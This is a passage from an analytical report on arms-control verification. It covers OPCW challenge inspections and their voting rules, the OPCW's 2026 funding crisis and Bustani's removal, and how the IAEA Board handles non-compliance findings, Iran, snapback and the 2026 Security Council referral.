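Once the team has arrived, the two sides have to agree on the boundary of the site. If the host rejects the requested boundary, it has 24 hours to propose another, which must enclose the whole of the requested area. The host must bring the team to the boundary within 36 hours of arrival. Negotiations can continue there for another 72 hours, after which the host's boundary becomes final, so the host must let inspectors in within 108 hours of their arrival. With the minimum 12 hours' notice included, a violator could have five days to clean up an undeclared site. At a declared chemical plant, inspectors can expect to get in after about 27 hours, which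 allows up to 24 to reach the boundary and up to three for a briefing.

The Convention partly makes up for this delay through exit monitoring. Within 12 hours of the team's arrival, the host must start recording vehicles that leave the site, and the inspectors take over once they reach the boundary. They can check departing vehicles and take air, soil and wipe samples in a band up to 50 metres wide outside the boundary. They cannot inspect people leaving the site or their private cars. The delay is therefore more useful to a violator hiding documents than to one hiding a production line.

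Inside the site, a procedure called managed access lets the host and the inspectors negotiate what the team can see. The host can remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It can limit sample analysis to checking for listed chemicals or their breakdown products, or ask inspectors to pick a given share of the buildings at random to inspect. In return, it must make every reasonable effort to show that whatever it has hidden is unrelated to the suspected breach, for example by lifting part of a cover or letting an inspector look into a room from the doorway.

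This arrangement lets inspectors check a military base for chemical weapons without exposing all its other secrets. It also gives the host considerable control over the inspection, which can last longer than 84 hours only if the host agrees.

The team submits a preliminary report within 72 hours of returning to its base. The inspected state receives a draft of the final report within 20 days of the inspection and can ask the secretariat to withhold confidential details unrelated to chemical weapons. The report must assess how well the inspected state cooperated. When the Executive Council reviews the report, it also considers whether the requesting state abused its right to an inspection and, if so, whether that state should pay some of the cost.

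### Votes to stop an inspection and votes to approve one

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which bans all nuclear explosions, has the opposite voting rule. The treaty text from CTBTO (2023), the organisation preparing for its entry into force, allows any state party to request an on-site inspection, but at least 30 of the governing board's 51 members must approve the request within 96 hours. Arms control specialists call this a green-light procedure and the OPCW's a red-light procedure. The treaty opened for signature in 1996 but is not in force, because some of the 44 states whose ratification it requires have not ratified it.

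The table shows how many states it takes to prevent an inspection under each rule. The IAEA's special inspections differ because the agency can request one without a vote. The Board's vote decides only whether access is essential and urgent.

| Decision | Members | Votes needed | What prevents it | Effect of abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPCW: stop a challenge inspection | 41 | 31 to stop | 31 votes to stop | Helps the inspection go ahead |
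| Test-ban treaty: approve an on-site inspection | 51 | 30 to approve | 22 members voting no, abstaining or absent | Same as voting no |
| IAEA: declare access essential and urgent | 35 | More yes than no votes | As many no as yes votes, or 18 if all 35 vote | Neutral |

Abstentions alone cannot stop a challenge inspection, but under the test-ban treaty, 22 abstentions are enough to prevent an inspection even if nobody votes against it.

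These numbers change if both states in the dispute sit on the board, since neither can vote. At the OPCW, 31 of the remaining 39 members would have to vote to stop the inspection, so it would go ahead if nine declined to do so. Under the test-ban treaty, 20 of the remaining 49 members could block an inspection by withholding their support.

The rules also give regional groups very different amounts of power. The Western group at the OPCW has ten seats, so it needs only one more state to keep the others from stopping any challenge inspection. Under the test-ban treaty, the three largest regional groups together have 29 seats, so an inspection needs votes from at least four of the six groups.

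The test-ban treaty's threshold for ordering an inspection is demanding but not impossible to meet. It requires thirty votes, or 59% of the treaty's Executive Council. The IAEA's two 2026 resolutions on Iran won at least that share of the IAEA's own board, but its June 2025 resolution did not.

The higher hurdle has some justification, because a test-ban inspection can last 60 days, with a possible extension of 70 more, and may involve drilling. The treaty makes an inspection harder to stop once it is under way. The team reports on its progress within 25 days, and the inspection continues unless at least 26 members vote to end it. Drilling and the extension each need 26 votes in favour.

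The test-ban treaty also has stronger penalties for frivolous or abusive requests. The board can charge the requesting state for preparations, suspend its right to request inspections or bar it from serving on the board for a time. These penalties deal with abuse without requiring a majority to approve every honest request. The OPCW's rule has never been used, which is its main weakness, but it is the better model for a body that needs to act against a well-connected state because hesitant governments cannot block an inspection by doing nothing.

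### Why no state has requested a challenge inspection

No state party has requested a challenge inspection since the Chemical Weapons Convention entered into force in 1997, despite many accusations of breaches. Cuba, for example, accused the United States of breaches at its Guantánamo Bay base but never asked for an inspection. In May 2002, 28 experts from eight countries met in Washington to identify the logistical, communications and political problems that a challenge inspection might raise, according to the Office of Justice Programs, part of the US Department of Justice. By then, some officials and analysts feared that the procedure would lose its deterrent effect if states never used it.

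The most favourable explanation is that the threat of inspection has been enough to deter violations. This is difficult to test because deterred violations can't be observed. Syria is evidence against it. The country was a state party, so any other state party could have requested an inspection there, but the Joint Investigative Mechanism concluded in 2016 that forces loyal to the government had carried out at least three chlorine attacks. Still, challenge inspections may deter secret production better than they deter the open use of a common industrial chemical.

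Another explanation is that states prefer less hostile methods. According to UNIDIR, the OPCW treated many early administrative failures as "implementation deficiencies" and offered help, to avoid the political animosity that calling them non-compliance would cause. From April 2014, an OPCW Fact-Finding Mission investigated alleged attacks in Syria. The Century Foundation, an American think tank, says the mission rested on an agreement between the Syrian foreign ministry and the OPCW's director-general. Such agreements can get inspectors into a country without a formal accusation, but they also give the suspected state a say in the terms.

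*Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the United States and its allies should have requested a challenge inspection in April 2018 instead of bombing Syrian sites. The strikes came seven days after the chemical attack in Douma. In principle, a challenge inspection could have reached even an undeclared site within that time, although the war would have made the inspection dangerous and Syria might have refused it.

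A requesting state also takes political risks. It may have to reveal intelligence to justify its suspicion. If the inspectors find nothing, the accused state can claim to have been cleared, even if it used the five days to remove the evidence. The accused state can also retaliate by requesting an inspection of its accuser.

Russia and Iran once put their own plan for inspections in Syria to the OPCW Executive Council, which voted it down. Either state could have requested a challenge inspection without winning a vote. Western diplomats told The Century Foundation that they were unsure of the plan's purpose but suspected it was meant to cause confusion or discredit later inspections.

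Political risk and the option of milder methods explain the record better than deterrence does. Political risk probably matters more, because it also explains why states left accusations unresolved when no agreed mission was available. The OPCW's rule removes the need to find a majority, but one government still has to be willing to make the accusation.

### What inspectors need besides a right to enter

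Inspectors who visit only declared sites can check whether a declaration is correct, but not whether it is complete. To look for undeclared activities, the IAEA compares a state's declarations with its own inspection results, satellite images, scientific publications and information from other governments. States can also choose to accept an Additional Protocol, which opens more of their nuclear industry to the agency, from mines to waste. According to UNIDIR, the director-general had reported breaches by eight states to the Board by 2020, and none of them had such a protocol in force at the time. A state with something to hide is less likely to accept the protocol, so this does not prove that the protocol prevents violations.

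It is harder to check that a declaration is complete for chemicals than for nuclear material. The IAEA can account for nuclear material by quantity, but dangerous chemicals also have many peaceful uses. UNIDIR says the OPCW must usually rely on methods closer to risk assessment and spot checks. In 2003 the OPCW's scientific advisers warned that its inspections, "perhaps with the exception of challenge inspection", could not detect the misuse of unlisted chemicals.

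The equipment added to the problem. Tucker described an analyser that weighed 1,500 kilograms with its accessories and was expensive to transport. To protect trade secrets, inspectors ran its software in a "blinded" mode that identified only listed chemicals and their stable breakdown products, so an unlisted warfare agent would not have appeared in the results. States added novichok nerve agents, one of his main examples of unlisted agents, to the schedules in 2019, but a state can still develop a new unlisted compound.

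Evidence also has to withstand a challenge from the accused state. The OPCW sends samples to a network of Designated Laboratories, which must be accredited and regularly pass its proficiency tests. Its own central laboratory prepares control samples to send with the real ones and oversees the chain of custody, the record of who held each sample between collection and analysis. Without this record, the accused state could claim that someone had tampered with a sample. Inspectors' papers, samples and approved equipment have legal protection similar to that of diplomats, as the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site explains.

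States and companies will not admit inspectors if inspections give away their secrets. The American Chemistry Council's Garrity Baker argued that sample analysis could reveal manufacturing processes to competitors. Tucker thought this fear was exaggerated, because the OPCW secretariat had handled large amounts of confidential data without a significant breach. The IAEA Statute bars the agency's staff from disclosing industrial secrets. Safeguards agreements allow the agency to give the Board specific information about a state only where the agency's work requires it.

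Confidentiality prevents other governments from fully checking the inspectors' conclusions. After a challenge inspection, detailed information about the suspected breach stays with the OPCW secretariat. By contrast, the test-ban treaty lets every state party obtain both raw and processed data from its worldwide network of monitoring stations, so each state's own scientists can judge whether a tremor looks like an explosion.

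The IAEA has no intelligence service and usually needs outside help to find secret nuclear plants, but a government that provides intelligence may share only what suits it or refuse to explain how it knows. The agency therefore compares this intelligence with what it has learned through its own verification and gives the suspected state a chance to explain any inconsistency. Under the test-ban treaty, a request for an on-site inspection must use data from the monitoring network, a state's own technical monitoring, or both. States must gather their own data in line with international law.

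### When the host refuses

No treaty body can force its way into a site, so even an inspection that no other state can stop depends on the host letting inspectors in. North Korea kept inspectors out in 1993, and in April 2009 it expelled those who had since returned. The IAEA has conducted no inspections there since then and relies on satellite images and other open sources. Iran has also refused access.

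A legal right of access still matters because it makes refusal a breach in itself. The IAEA counts obstructing its inspectors as non-compliance, so in 1993 its Board could act against North Korea without first proving what the country was hiding. But a state that expects inspectors to uncover a weapons programme may prefer to refuse them and accept the penalty.

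## How funding and appointments put pressure on a secretariat

Inspectors with a right of entry still need flights, equipment and laboratory work, and a treaty body's members pay for nearly all of it. A large contributor that stops paying can halt inspections that it could not have blocked by voting. Governments can also try to replace the director-general. Both kinds of pressure bypass the Security Council, so independence from its veto does not protect a secretariat from them.

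### Where the money comes from

An assessed contribution is the share of the budget that each member is legally bound to pay. The OPCW sets these shares using the UN budget scale, which depends mainly on national income. The United States has the largest share, at 22% according to a Congressional Research Service paper. A voluntary contribution is an additional gift, and the donor usually chooses how the money is used. The OPCW keeps these gifts in trust funds, including one for its missions in Syria.

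The secretariat also has a working capital reserve, which it uses to pay bills when contributions are late and refills when they arrive. The director-general told the conference that the secretariat had to draw €2.5 million from this reserve in September 2019 because members had not paid on time (OPCW, 2019). The reserve is too small to cover contributions that are never paid.

The main penalty for not paying is the loss of the vote. Under Article VIII of the Chemical Weapons Convention, a member cannot vote once its arrears reach the amount of its contributions due for the previous two full years. The conference can still let the member vote if circumstances beyond its control prevented it from paying. The IAEA Statute has almost the same rule.

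The UN Charter also takes away the General Assembly vote of a member that falls two years behind on its contributions, but the rule's history suggests that members hesitate to use it against a great power. By 1964 the Soviet Union had passed the two-year limit because it refused to pay for peacekeeping operations. The General Assembly went through almost a whole session without formal votes to avoid deciding whether the Soviet Union could vote. The United States gave up trying to enforce the rule in 1965.

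### The OPCW's 2026 funding crisis

The United States voted for the OPCW's 2026 budget and then left most of its share unpaid. In July the organisation's financial advisory body called the situation "precarious" and warned that the secretariat might have to cancel or postpone inspections from mid-August. *Time To Fund the OPCW* (Erath, 2026) reproduces a September letter in which Gregory Koblentz, an expert on chemical and biological weapons, and 18 others urged Secretary of State Marco Rubio to pay.

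By mid-October 2026 the United States had paid about 20% of its OPCW contribution for the year, according to a Washington Post report relayed in Prime's *США выплатили 20% от положенных взносов в ОЗХО, пишет WP* (2026). Sabrina Dallafior, a Swiss diplomat who became director-general in July, warned that month that the OPCW had received less than 65% of all contributions for 2026. Life.ru's *ОЗХО приостановит часть работы с 1 декабря из-за долгов на €20 млн* reports that staff were by then drawing up emergency financial plans instead of doing their normal work.

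Dallafior told the annual conference when it opened on 23 November that members had failed to pay about €20 million, a quarter of the budget, according to TASS's *OPCW to partially suspend operations starting December 1*. The secretariat had also used up its €8 million reserve, she said. She had told every division to pause operational work from 1 December and revise its plans for 2027. In an email to staff quoted in The Times of Israel's *Missing US payments leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis*, she said the pause would extend to activities "partly funded through voluntary contributions", including deployments to Syria to deal with leftover chemical weapons. She also told the conference that planned operations would stop from 1 January unless the arrears arrived very soon, according to Kommersant's *Глава ОЗХО предупредила о риске прекращения операций в организации с 1 января*.

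The email described the debtor only as the OPCW's "largest payer". Koblentz told Reuters that the American contribution for 2026 was €17 million and the United States had paid 20% of it, which left about €13.6 million owing. If the United States paid nothing more before the conference, it accounted for roughly two thirds of the shortfall, and the other late payers together owed a little over €6 million, which the reserve could have covered. *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (Deutsch, 2026) puts the annual budget at €83 million, so the reserve covered only about five weeks of spending.

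The United States was in no immediate danger of losing its vote under the two-year rule. If it paid nothing further and its dues stayed at €17 million a year, it would owe about €31 million at the end of 2027, ignoring any older debts. That is less than two years' dues (€34 million), so it could still vote in 2028. One small payment in 2026 would have let it keep its vote for another year.

On 24 November a State Department spokesperson declined to discuss specific payments. The department said it wanted the OPCW to fulfil its mission and to use its budget as efficiently as possible, according to HeadTopics' *OPCW事務局長が財政危機を表明 米国拠出金未納が主因*. This does not explain why the money was missing. Erath suspects the cause was simply Washington's general scepticism about international organisations, which is plausible because the administration had also left many other UN contributions unpaid. If so,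 the crisis had little to do with the inspectors' findings, and better inspections would not have prevented it.

In November Germany gave €1.4 million and Spain €350,000, but El Balad's *منظمة حظر الأسلحة الكيميائية قد تعلق أنشطتها في يناير 2027.. اعرف السبب* notes that both contributions went to specific trust funds and could not cover the shortfall in the general budget. Britain gave the Syria fund another £350,000. Trust funds pay for extra missions, but those missions rely on the organisation's regular staff and equipment.

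The Executive Council had meanwhile unanimously backed a revised budget for 2027. In the Department for Energy Security & Net Zero's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*, Britain welcomed the budget's return to 241 chemical plant inspections a year. The members therefore agreed to more inspections while the secretariat could not afford those it had planned. The conference ended on 27 November, and by early December there was no public report that the United States had paid the rest or that the paused work had resumed.

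### Russia's partial withholding

Russia has used its contributions differently, against the OPCW's Investigation and Identification Team, which names those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. Russia tried to stop the conference from funding the team. Evenimentul Zilei's *Atacuri chimice în Siria?* reports that the OPCW had always adopted its budget without a vote until 2018, when Russia and Iran requested one. They lost that vote and another in November 2019. Delfi's *Rusijai nepavyko užblokuoti naujo tyrimo dėl cheminių ginklų Sirijoje* reports that 106 states voted for the 2020 budget, which included the team's money, and 19 voted against, among them Russia and China. With 106 votes in favour, opponents would have needed 54 to block it.

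The team probably benefited from sharing a budget with the rest of the OPCW's work. A state that wanted to cut off the team's funding had to vote against the entire budget, and rejecting it would have paralysed the OPCW. Governments that had doubts about the team but did not want to shut down chemical inspections had good reason not to join Russia in opposing the budget.

Russia's ambassador, Alexander Shulgin, also objected to paying for the team with voluntary contributions. He argued that donors would in effect be hiring investigators to write the conclusions they wanted. This is a reasonable worry about any investigation that depends on voluntary funding from interested governments. The obvious remedy is to use assessed contributions, which all members pay under a fixed formula, but Russia voted against that as well.

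Russian foreign ministry spokeswoman Maria Zakharova said Russia would withhold part of its dues over a body "created by the US", according to MirTesen's *МИД*, a repost of a Russian news item. The item does not name the body, but the description fits the attribution team. Zakharova also acknowledged that every state party must contribute to the regular budget. The Convention gives members no right to choose which parts of it they fund.

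Withholding of this kind does much less damage than the American arrears. The secretariat can spread a small loss across its whole budget, so the team does not lose its funding when one state subtracts its share. But the arrears rule is almost useless against such withholding, because a state that held back 5% of its dues every year would take 40 years to reach the two-year limit.

### The removal of José Bustani

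Members can also use funding to contest an appointment. On 1 December 2026 the United States threatened to withhold funding from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization unless it reversed the appointment of a new inspector-general. The Straits Times' *US threatens to withhold funding from UN food agency over disputed appointment* reports that more than 20 countries shared the American objections to how the agency had chosen him. Such pressure can have a legitimate purpose, since members need some way to respond if a director-general ignores the rules. But a powerful member can also use it to remove a director-general, as happened at the OPCW in 2002.

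José Bustani, a Brazilian diplomat, was the OPCW's first director-general. The conference appointed him in 1997 and reappointed him in 2000, without opposition, for a second term due to end in May 2005. The United States turned against him and accused him of mismanaging the organisation's finances and staff. Bustani believed the real reason was his attempt to bring Iraq into the Convention. OPCW inspections there could have weakened the American case for war.

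In March 2002 the United States asked the Executive Council to declare that it had no confidence in Bustani. 17 members voted for the motion, five voted against and 18 abstained, leaving it short of the 28 votes it needed. The United States then called a special session of the conference. Press reports at the time said the United States had also threatened to stop paying its dues if he stayed. On 22 April the conference dismissed him by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions.

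Only about a third of the OPCW's 145 members at the time voted to dismiss Bustani. The motion passed because the conference, unlike the Executive Council, does not count abstentions. If 18 of the 43 abstainers had voted no, he would have kept his post.

Bustani appealed to the Administrative Tribunal of the International Labour Organization (ILO), which hears employment disputes for many international bodies, including the OPCW. The tribunal set aside the dismissal in July 2003. It reasoned that a fixed term protects the head of an organisation from political pressure, and that this protection would be worthless if members could end the term whenever they liked. It said members could dismiss a director-general for grave misconduct, but only after a fair procedure before an independent and impartial body. The tribunal awarded Bustani his salary for the rest of the term and €50,000 in moral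 damages.

The ruling came almost 15 months after the vote. Bustani had not asked for his job back, and the OPCW already had a new director-general, Rogelio Pfirter of Argentina. The United States had secured Bustani's removal, and the OPCW had to pay him compensation.

### Which remedies would have helped

The table applies four common proposals to the three cases.

| Remedy | US arrears, 2026 | Russian withholding | Bustani's removal |
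|---|---|---|---|
| Larger reserve | Postpones the crisis | Covers the loss for years | No effect |
| Multi-year budgets and assessments | No effect if the state refuses to pay | Fewer budget votes to fight over | No effect |
| Fees on industry | Cover the gap if companies pay directly | Cover the loss | Weaken the threat to withhold dues |
| Fixed term, removal only for cause | No effect | No effect | Probably prevents it |

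A reserve of €20 million would have carried the OPCW through 2026, but not through a second year of the same arrears unless the United States eventually paid. Members would also have to fund the reserve, and if they used the usual scale, the United States would owe the largest share.

In 2021 the OPCW's conference moved to a two-year budget by 102 votes to 12, with 18 abstentions, according to The Trench's *OPCW*. The change was meant to help with long-term planning, and it also gives opponents fewer chances to challenge a disputed team's funding, but it did not prevent the 2026 crisis. Assessing several years' dues at once would probably do no better, because the United States did not pay the annual assessment, which was already binding. Some states also wanted separate votes on the programme and the budget. That could make the attribution team easier to target, because opponents could reject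 its work without rejecting everyone's funding.

Fees on industry would do more to reduce dependence on a few governments. The World Intellectual Property Organization, a UN agency, gets most of its income from fees that inventors and companies pay for international patent applications. The OPCW could charge the chemical plants it inspects. A yearly fee of about €2,600 on each of the 5,225 unlisted plants that states had declared by 2006 would have raised the missing €13.6 million.

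But patent applicants pay because they want a patent. Few chemical companies want an inspection, so the OPCW would have to rely on governments to make them pay, and a government that withholds its own dues could also hold back the fees. The OPCW already bills states for checking the destruction of their declared weapons, and in 2019 its director-general had to urge members to pay those bills on time too. Fees would work best if companies needed something from the treaty body, such as a certificate they must have to export.

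A fixed term did not protect Bustani from dismissal, because the Convention does not specify when the conference may end a term early. A rule requiring an independent panel to find serious misconduct before any vote would have forced the United States to prove its accusations, and would probably have kept Bustani in office. Limiting directors-general to a single term would also remove the incentive to please powerful members to win reappointment, though under that rule Bustani would have left in 2001. Neither rule stops a government from withholding its dues until the director-general resigns, so job protection also requires secure funding.

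A lower ceiling on each member's share of the budget might be the most useful change. If no state paid more than 10% of the OPCW's budget, a state that refused to pay anything would leave a gap of at most about €8.3 million, only slightly more than the organisation's reserve in 2026. The other members would have to pay more, and they have shown little enthusiasm for that. China, also a permanent member of the Security Council, now has a share of about 20% on the UN scale, so it could cause a crisis nearly as large as one caused by the United States.

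## Findings of non-compliance and referral to the Security Council

An inspectorate with enough money and access can establish what happened at a site, but its report is not a formal finding that the state is in breach. At the IAEA, only the Board of Governors can make that finding. Journalists often treat the inspectors' report, the Board's finding of non-compliance and the referral to the Security Council as one event, although they can be years apart and have different effects.

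IAEA inspectors report facts, such as uranium particles at an undeclared site. The Board decides whether these facts amount to a breach and can refer the case to the Security Council. None of these steps establishes that the state is building a bomb. According to UNIDIR, the IAEA can decide only whether a state has kept to its safeguards agreement, not whether it has broken the NPT as a whole.

### What the Board must do and what it may do

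The rules come from the IAEA Statute and the standard comprehensive safeguards agreement.

| Step | Rule | Who acts | Must or may |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report non-compliance to the Board | Statute, Article XII.C | Inspectors, through the director-general | Must |
| Demand urgent action from the state | Agreement, paragraph 18 | Board | May |
| Find non-compliance | Statute, Article XII.C | Board | Disputed |
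| Call on the state to remedy the breach | Statute, Article XII.C | Board | Must, after a finding |
| Report the breach to all members, the Council and the General Assembly | Statute, Article XII.C | Board | Must, after a finding |
| Report that the agency cannot rule out diversion | Agreement, paragraph 19 | Board | May |
| Notify the Council of questions within its competence | Statute, Article III.B.4 | Agency | Must |
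| Cut assistance if the state does not correct the breach | Statute, Article XII.C | Board | May |

Paragraph 18 lets the Board demand actions that it considers essential and urgent for verification. The Board used this power in February 1993 to demand access to the North Korean sites. Paragraph 19 applies when the agency cannot verify that all nuclear material is accounted for, so the Board does not have to prove that any is missing.

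Article XII.C of the IAEA Statute says the Board "shall" report non-compliance, while paragraph 19 says it "may". UNIDIR concludes that in practice the decision rests with the Board. But the Statute requires the Board to report any non-compliance "which it finds to have occurred", so its discretion is over whether to make a finding. Once it has made one, it must report it, but it can choose when because the Statute sets no deadline.

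### The cases so far

The table covers the eight cases that UNIDIR describes and the second round with Iran. Votes are for, against and abstaining.

| Case | Board's decision | Vote | Reported to the Council | What the Council did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq | Finding, July 1991 | Large majority | For action | Already disarming Iraq; Resolution 707 in August 1991 |
| Romania | Chair's summary, June 1992 | None | For information | Nothing |
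| North Korea | Finding, April 1993 | 28–2–4 | For action | Resolution 825 in May 1993, without sanctions |
| Libya | Finding, March 2004 | Consensus | For information | Statement welcoming Libya's cooperation |
| South Korea | Chair's conclusion, November 2004 | None | No | – |
| Egypt | Chair's conclusion, early 2005 | None | No | – |
| Iran | Finding, September 2005 | 22–1–12 | Not yet | – |
| Iran | Referral, February 2006 | 27–3–5 | For action | Demands in July 2006, then sanctions |
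| Syria | Finding and referral, June 2011 | 17–6–11 | For action | Nothing |
| Iran | Finding, June 2025 | 19–3–11 | Not yet | – |
| Iran | Referral, September 2026 | 23–3–8 | For action | Met in October 2026; no known resolution by late November |

Only the 2006 referral of Iran led fairly directly to new sanctions. Iraq was already under sanctions when the Board found it non-compliant. The Board reported North Korea again in February 2003, but the Council imposed sanctions under Resolution 1718 only after the country's first nuclear test in October 2006.

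The Security Council did not respond to Syria's case. Israel had destroyed a building at Dair Alzour in 2007, and the IAEA concluded in 2011 that it had very likely been an undeclared reactor. Mark Hibbs, writing for the Carnegie Endowment (2011), noted that even some supporters of the IAEA Board's resolution against Syria doubted the American claim that a ruined reactor threatened world peace. He linked Russia's vote against the resolution partly to NATO's determination to help change the regime in Libya. UNIDIR describes the majority for every finding as overwhelming, but fewer than half of the Board's 35 members voted for the finding against Syria.

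Romania, Libya and South Korea reported their own breaches and fared much better. The Board referred none of them to the Council for action. Libya had worked towards nuclear weapons for years, a far more serious breach than South Korea's, yet the Board commended its cooperation and sent the case to the Council "for information purposes only". Within months the United States had lifted some of its sanctions on Libya. The Board can therefore use a mild referral to reward a state for admitting a breach, rather than to punish it.

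### South Korea, Egypt and the Board's discretion

In August 2004 South Korea told the IAEA that its scientists had enriched milligrams of uranium with lasers in 2000 without reporting it. Inspectors also found that the country had not reported work on separating plutonium. Egypt had not declared 67 kilograms of a uranium compound, some fuel rods containing uranium enriched to 10%, or experiments that continued until 2003. In both cases the Board expressed concern and its chair summed up the discussion, but the Board adopted no resolution and made no formal finding.

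Pierre Goldschmidt, a former head of the IAEA's safeguards department, thinks this was a mistake. He argues in *Exposing Nuclear Non-compliance* (2009) that both cases clearly met the legal test and that politics helped to keep them from the Council. South Korea was taking part in talks on North Korea's nuclear programme, and the Board had not yet found Iran in non-compliance for much worse breaches. The Board then probably hesitated to put Egypt in the same category as Iran. Iran later exploited the inconsistency to defend itself.

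Goldschmidt proposes that any special report by the director-general on a state should count as a report of non-compliance unless it says otherwise. He also wants the Board to correct the two precedents by making findings of non-compliance and sending them to the Council for information only, as it did with Libya. One objection is that the secretariat might then bury serious breaches in its annual safeguards report to avoid accusing anyone. Goldschmidt thinks this is unlikely, because the agency would lose its credibility if a breach it had played down turned out to be part of a secret programme.

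Peter Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the IAEA, defends the Board in the Arms Control Association's *Staying Credible*. He was answering an international commission that had urged the agency in 2009 to apply technical criteria and leave political judgements to the Council. Jenkins argues that the Board must consider whether a breach affects international peace and security, since Article III.B.4 links its reports to the Council's responsibilities. In his reading, the Board looked, without demanding proof, for signs such as deliberate concealment, undeclared work related to making fissile material, and grounds to suspect that the state intended to gain the capacity to produce nuclear weapons.

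Jenkins also opposes a precise definition of non-compliance, because a majority could use it to excuse a dangerous breach that the drafters had not foreseen. He does not want the director-general to make the findings either. In 2005 the director-general, Mohamed ElBaradei, opposed a finding against Iran, so Jenkins thinks there would probably have been none if ElBaradei had made the decision.

The text supports Jenkins on the Board's right to judge, and even Goldschmidt accepts that the Board need not make a finding every time. But Goldschmidt's remedy is better. Under the Libyan precedent, the Board can find a state in non-compliance and still treat it leniently, so leniency is a poor reason to withhold a finding. Jenkins concedes that a finding against South Korea would have helped the system, although he sees no lasting damage from its absence.

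### Iran from 2003 to 2015

The IAEA began reporting Iran's undeclared nuclear work in detail in June 2003. Its November report was damning, but Iran had just promised France, Germany and the United Kingdom that it would suspend enrichment and accept an Additional Protocol. The Board made no finding of non-compliance so that the agreement would have a chance to work. The agreement collapsed in August 2005, when Iran resumed converting uranium into the feed material for enrichment.

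On 24 September 2005 the Board found Iran in non-compliance. Anna Langenbach of the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies described the vote as highly unusual for a board that nearly always worked by consensus. According to Langenbach, the first draft would also have referred Iran to the Council, but the sponsors removed the referral because several members wanted more time for diplomacy. Russia and China argued that the IAEA could settle the matter itself, and both abstained. Iran responded by banning imports from several countries that had voted for the finding.

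The Board made the referral on 4 February 2006, this time with Russia and China voting in favour. It also asked Iran to suspend all enrichment and reprocessing. The Council took up that demand in Resolution 1696 in July, and imposed several rounds of sanctions after Iran refused. The four-month delay had not changed Iran's behaviour, but it had given the sponsors time to win over Russia and China, which could have vetoed the Council's resolutions.

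In 2015 Iran agreed to the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action with the five permanent members, Germany and the European Union. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme, and the UN lifted its sanctions in return. The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran stopped carrying out its nuclear commitments in February 2021.

### The finding of June 2025

The second finding grew out of a separate investigation. Since 2018 the IAEA had been asking Iran to explain uranium traces at places it had never declared as nuclear sites. The traces at two of these, Turquzabad and Varamin, were still unexplained in June 2024, when the Board censured Iran by 20 votes to 2 with 12 abstentions, according to USIP's *IAEA Board of Governors Censures Iran*.

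A year later, on 12 June 2025, the Board found that Iran's failures to cooperate since 2019 constituted non-compliance. In its resolution, quoted by the Saudi Gazette, the Board also used the language of paragraph 19, stating that the agency could not verify that there had been no diversion. It added, in the wording of Article III.B.4, that the case raised questions within the Security Council's competence. The Board now had every legal ground it needed for a referral, but it again put off making one.

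Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and the United States joined in on 22 June. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors by the end of the month for their safety. In July, Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency. The director-general, Rafael Grossi, replied that a state cannot suspend its safeguards agreement under any circumstances, according to the Persian text of an IAEA report published by the Iranian news site Tabnak. In September, Grossi and Iran's foreign minister agreed in Cairo on procedures for new inspections, but Iran declared the procedures void on 20 November, the day the Board adopted another resolution asking for regular reports on Iran's uranium.

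The Board made the finding in June 2025, before the bombing began, and it concerned the uranium traces, as Murphy explains. The Arms Control Association has misdated the finding to June 2026, which makes it look like a response to Iran's refusal to open its bombed sites.

### Snapback

The UN sanctions on Iran returned in September 2025 without a new Council decision to impose them. Resolution 2231, which endorsed the nuclear deal in 2015, had set up a procedure called snapback to restore them this way.

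A participant in the deal notified the Council of "significant non-performance" by Iran. The Council then had 30 days to adopt a resolution continuing the sanctions relief. If it did not, all the earlier sanctions returned automatically, so disagreement in the Council, which normally prevents sanctions, restored them.

Snapback therefore reversed the effect of the veto. Russia or China could have vetoed new sanctions, but to keep the old ones from returning they needed a resolution with at least nine votes and no veto from the United States, the United Kingdom or France. Snapback was a deliberate version of the reverse veto that had kept UNSCOM and UNMOVIC in existence.

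France, Germany and the United Kingdom started the snapback procedure against Iran in August 2025. On 19 September the Security Council voted on a draft to continue the sanctions relief, which got only four votes, too few to pass even without a veto. The sanctions returned on 27 September, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Debates Iran Nuclear Programme amid Dispute over ‘Snapback’ Sanctions*. They include an arms embargo, a ban on trade in missile technology and asset freezes. The IAEA Board's finding of non-compliance in June had strengthened the three governments' case, but the procedure did not require it. A complaint from any participant in the 2015 nuclear deal was enough, so Germany could have started the procedure alone, although it has no veto in the Council.

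Russia and China say that snapback never took effect. They argue that the United States gave up its rights when it left the deal, and that the European states lost theirs by violating it. The United Nations' *No Agreement on Way Forward, UN Political Chief Tells Security Council* reports that China also pointed to legal and procedural flaws in how the three had used snapback, at a Council meeting in December 2025. On this view, all the sanctions lapsed in October 2025, when the resolution was due to expire.

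Russia and China could not stop the sanctions from returning, but they have kept the UN from monitoring them. The Council's sanctions committee for Iran had no chair and no panel of experts in September 2026, according to The National's *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee* (2026). Arab News' *UN sanctions committee paralyzed as nuclear watchdog refers Iran to Security Council* adds that the committee had not met in the year since its revival. As with North Korea, the sanctions formally remain in place, but no UN panel of experts reports violations. Governments that accept snapback can still enforce the sanctions, but those that reject it do not have to explain themselves to a UN committee.

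Snapback also worked only because Russia and China had agreed to it in advance. They accepted it for one country and ten years, as part of a deal they wanted. A permanent member would be far less likely to accept a mechanism that covered its own conduct.

### The referral of September 2026

In June 2026, with Iran and the United States at war since February, the Board told Iran to declare its remaining enriched uranium and let inspectors verify it. Iran rejected the demand, according to Press TV's *Iran has rejected the IAEA resolution as politicized and provocative* (2026), which reflects Iran's official view. On 9 September, almost 15 months after the finding of non-compliance, the Board referred Iran to the Security Council. It asked Grossi to send the Council the referral resolution and the earlier ones, according to CTV News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security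 Council*. The Times of Israel's *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council for nuclear ‘non-compliance’* reports that one of the 35 members could not vote because it was behind on its contributions.

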